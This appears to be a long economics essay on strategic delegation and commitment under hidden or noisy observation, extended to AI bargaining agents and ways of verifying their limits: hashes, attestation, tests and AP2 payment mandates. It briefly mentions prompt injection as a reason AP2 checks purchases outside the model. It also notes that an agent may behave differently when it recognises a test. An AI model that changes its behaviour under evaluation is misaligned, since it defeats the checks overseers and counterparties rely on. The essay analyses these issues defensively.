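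Quantity competition changes in the same way when one firm moves after the other. Ludwick had found that the owner of the second firm gains from an aggressive manager. According to Koçkesen and Ok, she will generally want such a manager even if her contract is hidden, while the owner of the first firm will still choose not to delegate. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that when both sides can sign hidden contracts, those contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the other could force on it. In the ultimatum game above, both the low and the high offer meet this condition, so the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

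### Hiring as a signal

Koçkesen and Ok believe that the high offer is also the more reasonable prediction. They argue that a responder who expects a low offer would never pay for a delegate, because she would get $1 by playing the game herself and nothing by hiring a delegate with a weak contract. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore infer that the responder expects a high offer. She does not rely on a weak contract in any equilibrium that starts with a high offer, so he concludes that the contract is tough and makes the high offer. The responder can foresee this, so she hires a delegate.

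The argument depends on how a proposer explains a delegate he did not expect. He might decide that the responder hired one by mistake, in which case he learns little about the contract, or that he was wrong about how she meant to play. Koçkesen and Ok prefer the second explanation because hiring someone takes time and effort, and people seldom do it by accident. They formalize this preference as a well-supported equilibrium, which requires a player to interpret a surprising move in light of another equilibrium where that move would have been normal, if one exists. They prove that when the hiring cost is low enough and a better Nash equilibrium of the right kind exists, the principal always delegates and gains by it.

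One reason to be cautious about this is that, in the table, a weak contract is never worse for the responder than a tough one, and it is $1 better if the proposer makes the low offer. So once she has hired a delegate whose contract nobody can see, the weak contract is the safe choice. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that their equilibrium fails a common test, which repeatedly deletes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They reply that it passes if there is any chance, however small, that the proposer sees the contract, so the signal seems to need a little visibility. They also mention a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues on a different game, which gave only mixed support to the same kind of reasoning.

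An AI delegate is a harder case for the argument, but not because it is cheap, since in the model any cost above zero is enough. If using an agent costs one cent, a responder who gives it weak instructions and receives a low offer ends up with $0.99, less than the $1 she could have had by playing the game herself. In principle, then, paying even a cent shows that she wanted more than $1.

However, people use AI agents to save time. Koçkesen and Ok assume that a delegate only makes the principal's decisions in the game, and that the principal has no other use for her time. They note that if she did, she might delegate for non-strategic reasons. Suppose the agent costs one cent and saves the responder $0.50 worth of time. With weak instructions and a low offer, she now gets $1.49, more than the $1 she would get without the agent. A proposer who meets her agent can therefore infer that she is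 busy, but not whether she told it to refuse low offers.

Suppose the same numbers apply in a market with many such agents. If more than one in five had ordinary instructions to accept any deal that leaves the user better off, a proposer who could not tell the agents apart would make a low offer to all of them. A user who had chosen tough instructions would lose a dollar each time, because her agent would refuse a deal she wanted. She would do better to drop the instructions, which would make proposers even more confident that low offers will succeed. The equilibrium with high offers still exists, and it would hold if nearly everyone used tough instructions and proposers knew it, but Koçkesen and Ok's argument no longer rules out the equilibrium with low offers.

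The signal also works only if the proposer knows he is dealing with a delegate. He may not realize this if the agent does not disclose that it is AI, and most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index do not do so by default.

A buyer could perhaps restore the signal by paying for something that only a tough bargainer would want. If a company sold an expensive negotiating agent known for walking away from deals, few people would buy it for convenience, so a seller who recognised it would have good reason to take its refusals seriously. But she would then be reacting to the visible choice of product, from which she can already infer something about the configuration.

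### Incentives and instructions

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations in which hidden delegation helps, even when the principals could have played for themselves. Whether it helps depends on the type of delegation, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. They distinguish between giving a delegate incentives, meaning a payment scheme linked to results that lets him decide how to play, and giving him instructions, meaning a strategy he must follow.

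Schelling's employee whose directors have authorised at most $16,000 and a manager with orders to make exactly 20 units both act on instructions. The tough and weak contracts in the ultimatum game are incentives, because the delegate's fee depends only on the offer and whether she accepted it. Koçkesen and Ok deliberately chose to use incentives. Instructions give a principal a lot of control, but she has to be able to check that the delegate followed them. This is difficult if the strategy involves chance or covers offers that the proposer never made. With an incentive contract, the principal only needs to know how the game ended.

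People do not always treat instructions as strict rules. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set a minimum or maximum for the offer, and an intermediary then chose the amount. Apart from ruling out some offers, a limit affected the intermediaries' choices in much the same way as a suggestion they were free to ignore. They seem to have read the limit as a hint about what the proposer wanted.

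A user can give an AI agent an instruction, such as "never pay more than $16,000," or a goal, such as "get me a good price, but I really want this house," which leaves the tactics to the agent. The agent doesn't need a fee to comply with either, so a user can set an arbitrary limit more easily than she could with a human delegate.

The ease of configuring an agent makes a tough instruction less believable when the configuration is hidden. Revenue-based pay has uses apart from its effect on rivals, so a rival may correctly assume it is there without seeing it. An instruction to refuse a deal the user would like to accept is useful only for its effect on the other side. If the other side cannot see it, the user has no reason to give it, and the other side knows this. A spending cap is an exception to the extent that the user would want it anyway.

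Repetition can help because a rival who has seen a delegate refuse good offers has some evidence about how it will behave next time. The principal also gains a reason to keep the tough contract, since giving in once could spoil the delegate's reputation. An AI product that haggles with thousands of sellers will probably become known for its usual behaviour, but a seller can infer little from that about the limit one user has set for one purchase.

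### What people assume about a hidden contract

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in a laboratory ultimatum game. Either the proposer or the responder played through a delegate, and the other side could see some of the delegates' contracts but not others.

If Koçkesen and Ok are right, a responder with a hidden delegate should get better offers. In the experiment, responders whose delegation was unobserved instead received a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers. In the game above, this means the proposers thought the weak contract was too likely to justify a high offer.

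Proposers, on the other hand, got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. Fershtman and Gneezy point out that commitment cannot explain this, because a proposer already commits himself by making the only offer. Responders may have been less inclined to punish a low offer when it came from someone other than the person who would benefit. Delegation may therefore affect people in ways unrelated to the delegate's contract.

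Koçkesen and Ok agree that Fershtman and Gneezy's results do not fit the existing theories well, including Fershtman and Kalai's. But they say the experiment does not test their own theory, because it used a different set of contracts and players who delegated could not have chosen to play for themselves. A responder who has no choice about hiring a delegate cannot signal anything by hiring one. Fershtman and Gneezy did, however, include a version in which delegation was optional, at least for proposers. The experiment therefore does not refute the signalling argument, but it shows that proposers who know nothing about a contract may well assume that it is weak.

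That assumption may often be correct. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), responders could commit themselves before an ultimatum game, but they did so less aggressively than theory predicts. Owners in Huck, Müller and Normann's market experiment were also reluctant to choose aggressive contracts, even though their rivals could see the contracts. If many people avoid tough commitments even when they can make them, someone facing a hidden commitment has another reason to doubt that it exists.

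### When American firms had to publish their contracts

The disclosure rule that Bloomfield studied offers a test outside the laboratory. Before 2006, American public companies did not have to publish details of the incentives they gave their top executives. Few did so voluntarily, and later research suggests that rivals would have had little reason to trust what they published. The rule required companies to explain executive pay in detail in a document they send to shareholders before votes. Companies whose financial year ends in December had to comply in 2006, and the others in 2007.

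Bloomfield compared how often chief executives' pay depended on revenue before and after the change. The theory predicts an increase only in industries where one firm's aggression makes its rivals back off, as in quantity competition, and mainly among large firms, because a small firm can do little to influence its rivals. Bloomfield classified industries by how a rival's aggressiveness affects a firm's marginal profits, and checked the results using two other measures, based on how easily firms can change their production and how similar their products are. He used market share to measure a firm's influence.

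In the industries where rivals should back off, about 15% of firms had revenue-based pay before the rule. About 10% adopted it for the first time in the first year they had to comply, an increase of two thirds.

| Firms in these industries | Share adopting revenue-based pay in the first year of disclosure |
|---|---|
| All firms | About 10% |
| Above-median market share | More than 15% |
| Below-median market share | Less than 7% |

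The increase came in 2006 for the companies that had to comply in 2006 and in 2007 for the others, so a general change in fashion is unlikely to explain it. Bloomfield found no similar increase in industries where aggression provokes aggression. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because owners in those industries should want to discourage their managers from chasing sales, and a penalty for revenue would not show up as an increase in revenue-based pay.

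He also looked at what firms spent on production. When a firm adopted revenue-based pay, its own production costs were about 5% higher, both before and after the rule. Rivals responded only after the rule. In the industries where firms should back off according to the theory, a one standard deviation increase in rivals' use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs. He found no sign of this association when contracts were hidden. This closely matches Katz's reasoning that a contract affects the delegate even when it is hidden but affects a rival only if the rival can read it.

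Bloomfield calls the evidence about rivals' production descriptive and admits that classifying industries is notoriously difficult. The most obvious alternative explanation is that companies changed their pay schemes for ordinary reasons, such as protecting managers from unpredictable costs. He writes in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (2021) that economists usually see executive pay as a way to reward productive work, and that this view explains a good deal of what companies do. But he found no sign that large firms in the relevant industries changed how much risk their executives carried, as they might have if risk were the reason. The use of earnings and cash flow as performance measures did not change significantly either.

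Shareholders could also read the new documents, and companies may have changed their pay schemes to impress them. It isn't obvious why this would have led mostly large firms to adopt revenue-based pay, and only in industries where rivals should respond by competing less aggressively, but the study can't rule out every such explanation. Most large firms also did not adopt revenue-based pay in the first year, so disclosure made strategic pay more common but not universal.

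*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), the published version of the study, adds that production spending rose and profit margins fell as pay practices changed. Fershtman and Judd's model predicts both changes when firms compete on quantity.

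## How clearly and cheaply the other side must see

The American disclosure rule took executives' contracts from hidden to published in a single step. Many counterparts face something in between. A rival may hear about a contract from a source who is sometimes wrong, may have to pay a lawyer to read it, or may have to infer its terms from how the delegate behaves. In the simplest models, even a slightly imperfect view can eliminate the principal's entire benefit from a tough delegate, rather than just a small part of it. Economists have argued since the 1990s about how seriously to take this result.

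### A report that is right 99% of the time

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what remains of a first mover's advantage when the second mover sees the first move with a small chance of error. His example has two players with two actions each, and it can describe a principal who picks a delegate before a rival responds. She sends either a tough delegate or an ordinary one who shares her preferences, and the rival either yields or stands firm. (These labels are new here. The numbers are Bagwell's, as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces them.)

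| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough delegate** | principal 5, rival 2 | principal 3, rival 1 |
| **Ordinary delegate** | principal 6, rival 3 | principal 4, rival 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the principal gets one point more with an ordinary delegate than with a tough one. So if the rival can't see the delegate, she sends an ordinary one, he stands firm, and each gets 4. If he sees the delegate perfectly, he yields to a tough one, because yielding gets him 2 and standing firm gets him 1. He stands firm against an ordinary one, because that gets him 4 instead of 3. She therefore sends a tough delegate and gets 5.

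Now suppose the rival receives a report about the delegate that is right 99% of the time. If he is certain she will send a tough delegate, he will assume any report of an ordinary one is wrong and yield anyway. But if he yields regardless of the report, she can send an ordinary delegate and get 6. So there is no equilibrium in which she always sends a tough delegate.

If he is instead certain that she will send an ordinary delegate, he dismisses any report of a tough one as a mistake and stands firm. A tough delegate would then get her 3 instead of 4, so she sends an ordinary one. This is an equilibrium, and it gives her the same payoff as if he saw nothing.

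If both sides use pure strategies, meaning they don't randomize, the only outcome that survives is the one that would occur if the rival saw nothing. This holds even if the rival gets a report that is right 99.9999% of the time. As with Katz's hidden contracts, the rival is already certain what the principal chose, so the actual choice can't change the rival's mind.

### Leaving some room for doubt

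The argument fails if the rival is slightly less than certain that the delegate is tough. Suppose he thinks the chance is 98%, and a report that is right 99% of the time describes an ordinary delegate. Either the delegate is tough and the report is wrong, which had a probability of 0.98%, or the delegate is ordinary and the report is right, which had a probability of 1.98%. The chance that the delegate is tough is now about one in three. With these payoffs, the rival should yield only if that chance is at least one in two, so the report changes his choice from yielding to standing firm.

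Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied to Bagwell with mixed strategies, in which players choose between actions at random with fixed odds. They showed that when the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-view outcome. In the example, the principal sends a tough delegate 99% of the time. The rival always yields after a report of a tough delegate and yields 49% of the time after a report of an ordinary one. The rival's odds leave the principal indifferent between the two delegates, and she gets 4.99 on average.

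The same equilibrium exists for less accurate reports.

| Accuracy of the report | Principal sends a tough delegate | Rival yields after a report of an ordinary delegate | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | Never | 4.50 |

Turocy computed that it disappears when accuracy falls below 75%, and the principal is then back to 4.

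At 99% accuracy there are three equilibria. In the third, which is also mixed, the principal sends a tough delegate only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens applied a theory of how rational players choose between equilibria and found that they would choose the one worth 4.99. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, asked which equilibrium players would reach by trial and error. Of the learning and evolutionary processes they studied, only one always leads to an outcome near full commitment. The others can lead to the outcome without commitment, which is typically the only outcome that lasts. So theory alone doesn't settle how much a principal loses when the other side's view is slightly inaccurate.

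The mixed equilibrium is also strange because it requires the principal to send an ordinary delegate one time in a hundred, although nothing makes her stick to that frequency. Maggi (1999) avoids this in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* by assuming that the first mover knows something the rival doesn't.

In the quantity example, suppose the first owner chooses her output before her rival does, and only she knows her exact unit cost. If he could see her output perfectly, her best choice would be 70 minus her cost, which is 30 units at a cost of 40 and 32 units at a cost of 38. A rival who gets a slightly noisy report of 32 units can't dismiss it as an error, because her cost may well be 38. He cuts his own output, so she has a reason to produce more, and nobody has to randomise. Maggi finds that when the noise is small, the outcome must be close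 to the one with a perfect view, except possibly over a range of costs where all owners choose the same output and the rival learns nothing about the cost from seeing it.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) point out in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that Bagwell's result requires the rival to be certain of the first mover's move before observing it. They think such certainty is rare outside a model, and that seems right for AI agents. A seller doesn't know how much a particular buyer values the house, whether he set a limit, or whether he typed it correctly. She would therefore learn something from a fairly reliable report that the agent's limit is $16,000.

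### What people do with an unreliable report

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's claim in Berlin with payoffs much like his. The first mover earned 4.80 German marks if she committed and the second mover gave way, 1.60 if she committed and he resisted, and 3.20 in the outcome without commitment. In the noisy versions, the first mover wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The second mover responded before opening the envelope.

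Forty economics students played each of the three main versions for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. Another 22 people played a longer version.

| Accuracy of the report | First movers who committed themselves, first round | First movers who committed themselves, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

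If people played Bagwell's pure equilibrium, the last column should be close to zero in the noisy versions. Only the first round with 90% accuracy looks anything like that. Commitment was even more common with 99% accuracy than with a perfect view. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since some first movers in the perfect version seemed to try the other action just for a change.

Second movers mostly acted as if the report were true. In the noisy versions they received 212 reports that the first mover had committed herself, and they resisted only 16 times. First movers seem to have learned this and taken advantage of it. Their behaviour in the last round is consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. But the equilibrium also predicts how second movers respond to the opposite report, and there were too few of those reports to test this well. The game was very simple,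 with two actions and no way for a first mover to tamper with the report. If an AI agent's user could fake the evidence, a counterpart who knew this would have a better reason to ignore it.

A report that is sometimes missing does less damage than one that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the rival in Bagwell's example sees the delegate perfectly 60% of the time, otherwise learns nothing, and knows which has happened. If he expects a tough delegate, he yields when he sees nothing. A principal who sent an ordinary delegate would then get 6 when the rival missed it and 4 when he saw it, an average of 4.8. She does better to send a tough delegate for certain and get 5. The two choices would give her the same average if the rival saw the delegate half the time. With the payoffs in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, commitment in pure strategies requires that the rival see the delegate at least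 three quarters of the time.

In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran market experiments in which second movers saw either the first mover's choice or nothing. As the theory predicts, first movers gained more when their choice was more likely to be seen, although they didn't use the advantage fully. This suggests that an inspection of AI agents that sometimes openly fails may be better than one that sometimes gives a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

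### When looking costs something

A perfectly clear view can also fail if the rival has to pay for it. If he is certain he would see a tough delegate, he would learn nothing by looking, so he won't spend even a cent on it. The principal knows he won't look and sends an ordinary delegate. In pure strategies, a tiny cost of looking therefore has the same effect as complete secrecy.

Várdy showed this in 2004 for games with a limited number of actions, and found that mixed strategies can restore the value of commitment when the cost is low. Suppose inspecting the delegate in Bagwell's example costs the rival 0.01. The principal can send an ordinary delegate 1% of the time, which makes the rival's expected gain from looking equal to its cost, and the rival can look half the time. The principal then gets 5 on average, as much as if the rival could inspect the delegate perfectly at no cost.

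In many markets this remedy isn't available. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies players who can choose any level of effort rather than just two. Its argument also covers quantity competition with a straight-line demand curve, as in the earlier example, where a first mover whose output is visible makes 30 units and earns 450.

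Suppose the rival looks at her output half the time. She would then make 24 units, the most profitable compromise between influencing him when he looks and suiting the market when he doesn't. Any other output would earn her less, so she has no reason to randomise. But the rival can work out that she will make 24, and he would rather make his 18 units without paying to look. Once she realises that he has stopped looking, she no longer gains by making extra units to influence him, and each firm ends up making 20 units and earning 400. The same reasoning applies to any other probability that he looks, so the advantage disappears however small the cost of looking is.

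In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended this result to many standard games, including competition over prices. They also found that commitment becomes valuable again if players are not perfectly rational. A rival who can't fully predict the principal, or who knows that the principal makes mistakes, has a reason to look. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, an earlier experiment by Morgan and Vardy found that first movers kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive.

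Commitment also survives if looking reveals something that nobody could have predicted. Morgan and Várdy give the example of a long jumper whose rival might be able to work out how hard she will try, but not how far she will jump, because that partly depends on luck. If the cost of looking at her distance is low enough, he will look, and then her effort can influence him. They contrast this with lobbying, where a rival can find out how much a pressure group has spent but must wait until the vote to see how well the money has worked.

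A seller may be able to guess which instructions a buyer would give his AI agent, just as a rival can guess effort. But instructions don't determine exactly how a model will behave, and testing the agent could reveal quirks that even the buyer doesn't know about. A seller might therefore pay for a test even if he wouldn't pay for a copy of the instructions.

### Deciding whether to examine an AI agent

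Suppose sellers would accept $16,000 or more for houses worth $20,000 to buyers. Most buyers use agents that refuse to pay more than $17,000, and the rest use agents that will pay up to $19,000. A seller can ask for $17,000 without checking and be sure of a sale. Or she can spend $20 to examine the agent's configuration and ask for $2,000 more if it has the higher limit. Checking is worth the money only if more than 1% of the agents have the higher limit.

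If the share is smaller, no seller checks. A buyer then has little reason to keep the $17,000 limit, because sellers ask for $17,000 anyway and a higher limit protects him from losing the house if a seller wants more. As more buyers raise their limits, checking becomes worthwhile again. The market might settle with about 1% of agents on the higher limit and sellers checking occasionally, which would preserve most of the commitment. Morgan and Várdy's harsher result doesn't automatically apply here, because their proof requires payoffs that change smoothly, and a buyer's profit changes abruptly when a sale fails.

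Most of the effort in examining a configuration may go into understanding it. A price limit takes a second to read, but working out how a long set of instructions affects a model's behaviour could take days of testing. A buyer who wants the seller to see his limit could offer to pay for the inspection, but it might be more effective to put the limit in a document she needs to read anyway, such as proof that the agent has the authority and the money to buy.

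A seller may also prefer not to see what the other side has chosen. Schelling noticed that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, and a seller can get this advantage by visibly refusing to look. In the quantity example, the first owner's rival earns 400 instead of 225 if she knows that he can't see her output.

Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested whether people use this tactic. Two players each demanded a share of a sum of money, and received it only if their demands together did not exceed the sum. The proposer went first. If the proposer demanded 90%, a responder who saw this could do no better than demand the remaining 10%. But the responder could commit before the game not to see the proposer's demand, which made such a large demand risky. Responders learned to do this, but only after a long time. Refusing information seems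 unnatural for people, but a company could build it into an AI agent.

A seller's refusal to examine the buyer's agent also has to be believable. If she could still examine it for free at the last minute, the buyer may expect her to look. She could use an agent that can't read other agents' configurations, but then she has to convince the buyer that it can't, just as he has to convince her that his limit is real.

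When firms compete on price, a rival has the opposite interest. In the earlier example with similar products, both firms charge 55 and earn 675 if neither sees the other's price first. If one firm sets a visible price and the other responds, the first charges about 57.1 and the second about 55.7, and their profits rise to about 686 and 741. The second firm gains by looking, but even a small cost of looking would undo this outcome, because the second firm could predict the price of 57.1 without paying to look. It would do better to commit to looking, for example by installing software that checks the first firm's prices automatically.

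### Learning from behaviour

A rival who can't inspect a delegate at all may still learn about it by watching how it acts. Fershtman and Judd relied on this in their remark about repeated play. In the quantity example, the rival's manager will cut his output to 15 units without reading a contract once he has seen the first firm make 30 often enough to expect it again.

The first owner would still be tempted to tell her manager secretly to maximise profit, which would earn her about 506 a month instead of 450 until the rival noticed. Suppose the rival responds each month to her output of the month before, and her manager always chooses the most profitable output given the rival's. Her profit would fall to about 425 in the second month and 406 in the third, and then approach 400. By the end of the third month, her losses relative to 450 would exceed her gain from the first month. If the rival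 needed a year to notice, however, she would gain for a year. Learning from behaviour therefore restrains a principal only when the other side learns fairly quickly.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) studied this kind of learning with software delegates. Each user tells an agent her costs or how much she values the goods, and the agents then play the same game many times using regret minimisation. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always using the single best action in hindsight, and the method makes the average regret shrink towards zero. Kolumbus and Nisan found that users generally have an incentive to give their own agents false information.

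The quantity example shows why. If a user tells her agent that a unit costs 25 when it really costs 40, the agent will tend towards producing 30 units. The rival's agent never sees the false figure, but it learns that producing 15 units is now best. At her true cost, the user earns 450, as much as an owner who publishes an aggressive contract. If both users do this, each does best to claim a cost of 28, and they end up in the same prisoner's dilemma as the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model.

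Secrecy prevents the effect in Katz's model but not here, because the false cost stays in place while the rival agent adapts to its consequences. If the agents met only once, the rival would have nothing to learn from.

The incentive to lie depends on the rules of the market. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan studied second-price and first-price auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding for herself can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to her. But users of learning agents can gain by misstating that value to their own agents. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids and people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

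Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied delegates whose reactions rivals learn. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers, some of which changed prices within the day and others only once a week. The faster retailers charged less for the same products and reacted quickly when slower rivals changed their prices. In their model, each firm chooses an algorithm that sets its price in response to its rival's, and this can raise prices even without collusion.

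In the example with similar products, suppose the faster firm's algorithm matches the slower firm's price. The slower firm knows that it can't undercut its rival, so it charges 70, and each earns 900 instead of 675. The faster firm would then like to charge 60 and earn 1,200. The slower firm would not have charged 70 if it had expected this, so the faster firm gains from the algorithm only if it leaves the algorithm unchanged. A seller can learn such a rule without access to the code, by changing its own price a few times and watching how its rival responds.

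All these models assume that something about the delegate stays the same while the other side responds, but they differ in how long it must stay that way.

| Model | How the other side finds out | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bagwell; Morgan and Várdy | A report or an inspection before it acts | The first mover's choice, until the single game is over |
| Fershtman and Judd's remark on repeated play | Past behaviour in the market | The manager's contract, for longer than rivals need to learn it |
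| Kolumbus and Nisan | Many rounds of play | The costs or values the user entered, for the whole series, while the agent's actions change |
| Brown and MacKay | The algorithm's reactions to price changes | The pricing rule, while prices move many times |

For an AI agent, these periods could last from seconds to months. If two agents agree on a price within three seconds of an inspection, the buyer's limit only has to hold for three seconds. In a house sale that takes six weeks, the seller needs to know that the buyer can't raise the limit in the fifth week. If she relies on the agent's past behaviour instead of an inspection, the limit must already have been in place during the sales she learned from. An update to the underlying model can make those sales a poor guide even if the buyer has changed nothing.

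## Showing an AI agent's configuration and keeping it fixed

Suppose the buyer in Schelling's house sale sends an AI agent and tells the seller that the agent will never pay more than $16,000. The seller has good reason to lower her price only if four claims are true.

| Claim | How it could turn out to be false |
|---|---|
| **Content:** the configuration contains this limit | The limit is really $19,000, or the instructions allow exceptions |
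| **Identity:** the agent she is dealing with runs this configuration | The buyer shows her one set of instructions and uses another |
| **Duration:** the configuration stays in force until the deal closes | He raises the limit a week later |
| **Follow-through:** he stands by whatever the agent does | The agent walks away and he phones her the next day, or it agrees and he doesn't pay |

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about bargaining between powerful future AI systems, Leskelä defines commitment ability as the ability to give others a picture of one's future behaviour that matches one's own. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that such systems would read each other's source code. Leskelä doubts this, because today's methods produce large learned networks that may stay as hard to read as human brains. Handing over all of a model's weights therefore explains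 very little about how it will behave. A price limit is much easier to show, since it is a single number that can be stored outside the model.

### Showing a file and proving that it runs

The buyer's simplest option is to copy his agent's instructions into an email. Anyone can do this today for free, but it supports only the claim about what the configuration contains, and it depends on his honesty. He may also be unable to show everything, because the developer's system prompt is usually hidden from him too.

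A cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file, makes the file harder to change unnoticed. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the buyer publishes the hash of his instructions before the talks and shows the instructions later, the seller can repeat the calculation to check that the buyer hasn't changed them. Hashing takes very little computation, and software has relied on it for decades.

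The hash doesn't prove that the agent uses the file, though. The buyer could also publish hashes of several files and later reveal whichever one suits him. If he reveals the file only after the sale, he does so too late to lower the seller's demand, unless he stated his limit at the start and owes a penalty if the file shows a different one. He also has to add random text to a short limit before hashing it. Otherwise the seller could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $20,000 and find the match in under a second.

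Attestation is technical proof that a stated program or model is the one actually running. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A seller who has a copy of the program can hash it herself and check that the results match. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with this feature, and cloud companies rent them out.

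But the buyer rarely controls the machine his agent runs on. Most agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the companies running those models would have to provide the attestation. The buyer could instead rent a suitable machine and run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Owning the machine would make his attestation less convincing, because researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly found ways to extract their secrets.

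Attestation shows what is running at one moment. It can also support the claim about duration if the program has no function for changing the limit and the seller can confirm this in the code. The buyer could still switch the program off and start another. Leskelä suggests going further and training an agent for a single bargain while the other side watches the training, but that would be far too expensive for the sale of one house.

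A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the buyer could prove that a reply came from a particular model, using instructions whose hash he had published, while keeping the weights and instructions secret. For a large language model, such a proof takes far more computation than the reply itself, so this is still mostly a research topic. Proving something about a simple rule takes much less computation. If the limit is set in a line of ordinary code, the buyer can prove that it is no higher than $16,000 without involving the model.

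### Tests and certificates

The seller could also test the agent through its normal interface without looking inside it, for example by having her own software repeatedly offer it a similar house at $17,000. If it refuses every time in 100 independent trials, she can be about 95% confident that it would accept such an offer less than 3% of the time. To lower that 3% to 1%, she would need about 300 trials, again with no acceptances.

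Tests like these take little effort and are already possible wherever the buyer allows them. But the buyer can change the instructions as soon as the test is over, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Testing may also reveal more to the seller than the buyer wants. If the agent answers consistently, the seller can halve the range of possible limits with each offer, so 15 offers are enough to find the exact limit among 20,000 whole-dollar amounts.

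A third party could read the whole configuration in confidence and certify only that the limit is $16,000 and that nothing in the instructions allows an exception. The certificate would help show that the running agent uses this configuration, and will keep using it, only if the certifier also monitors the agent and controls changes to it. Software companies routinely pay for security audits, but there doesn't yet seem to be an established service that certifies an agent's bargaining limit.

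Leskelä considers an extreme version of this, in which AI systems that can't understand each other jointly build a much more capable one to check their commitments. The checker might need to be enormously more capable than the systems it checks, since humans still mostly can't explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. It isn't clear that the gains from better commitments would justify building such a system, so Leskelä also describes a network of trust that would take fewer resources. If A can verify B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of past dealings, then B can vouch for A and C to each other. An online marketplace that already knows both buyer and seller could play B's role today.

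### What a seller sees in a payment mandate

A spending limit can be set outside an agent's prompt. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts a user's limits into digitally signed records called mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or message takes control of an agent. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and uses ordinary code outside the model to check each purchase. This removes part of the need to identify the agent. If the payment system rejects anything above $16,000, the seller can rely on that limit without knowing which model the buyer is using.

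Leskelä similarly points out that outsiders can understand simple automatic mechanisms without understanding the system that set them up. One example is the automatic nuclear retaliation system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built, though it hardly mentioned the system to outsiders. Such mechanisms are rigid and can't represent complicated agreements.

A user who wants an agent to shop on its own under AP2 approves two "open" mandates on a screen that the AI model doesn't control. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable goods and shops. The Payment Mandate can set a maximum amount, the permitted payees and the payment method. Once the agent finds a suitable item, the merchant signs a cart with a final price, and the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that cart.

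The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate goes to the user's credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the payment network and the company that processes the merchant's payments, so the merchant normally never sees the price ceiling. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires the agent to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that the recipient needs to check the purchase, so the merchant need not learn which other products the user would have accepted.

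This secrecy protects the user. In the documentation's sample purchase, a user authorises up to $200 and the agent buys limited-edition sneakers for $199. If the shop would have accepted $150, a good haggler might have paid much less than $199, but if the shop had seen the $200 limit first, it would have had little reason to go lower.

This protection can fail when one company takes on several roles. For example, a merchant that processes its own payments could see the ceiling. By then it has signed a cart with a price, but it might reject the purchase and quote a higher price, or remember the ceiling for next time.

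AP2 also lets a merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs ask him to confirm the purchase himself. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes, but a merchant that wanted more money could perhaps use the request to reach the user, who can raise the agent's limit. Schelling's employee, by contrast, got a good price because his directors could not meet again for months.

Mandates can expire, and the sample ones last an hour. Expiry ends the agent's authority to pay, but the buyer can still sign a new mandate with a higher ceiling. A mandate for $16,000 proves only that the agent may spend up to $16,000. A seller deciding whether to hold out for $17,000 wants to know that the buyer can't authorise more, and she can't learn that from the mandate even if he chooses to show it to her.

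The table compares all these methods.

| Method | Content | Identity | Duration | Follow-through | Cost and maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the prompt | If the buyer is honest | No | No | No | Free; available |
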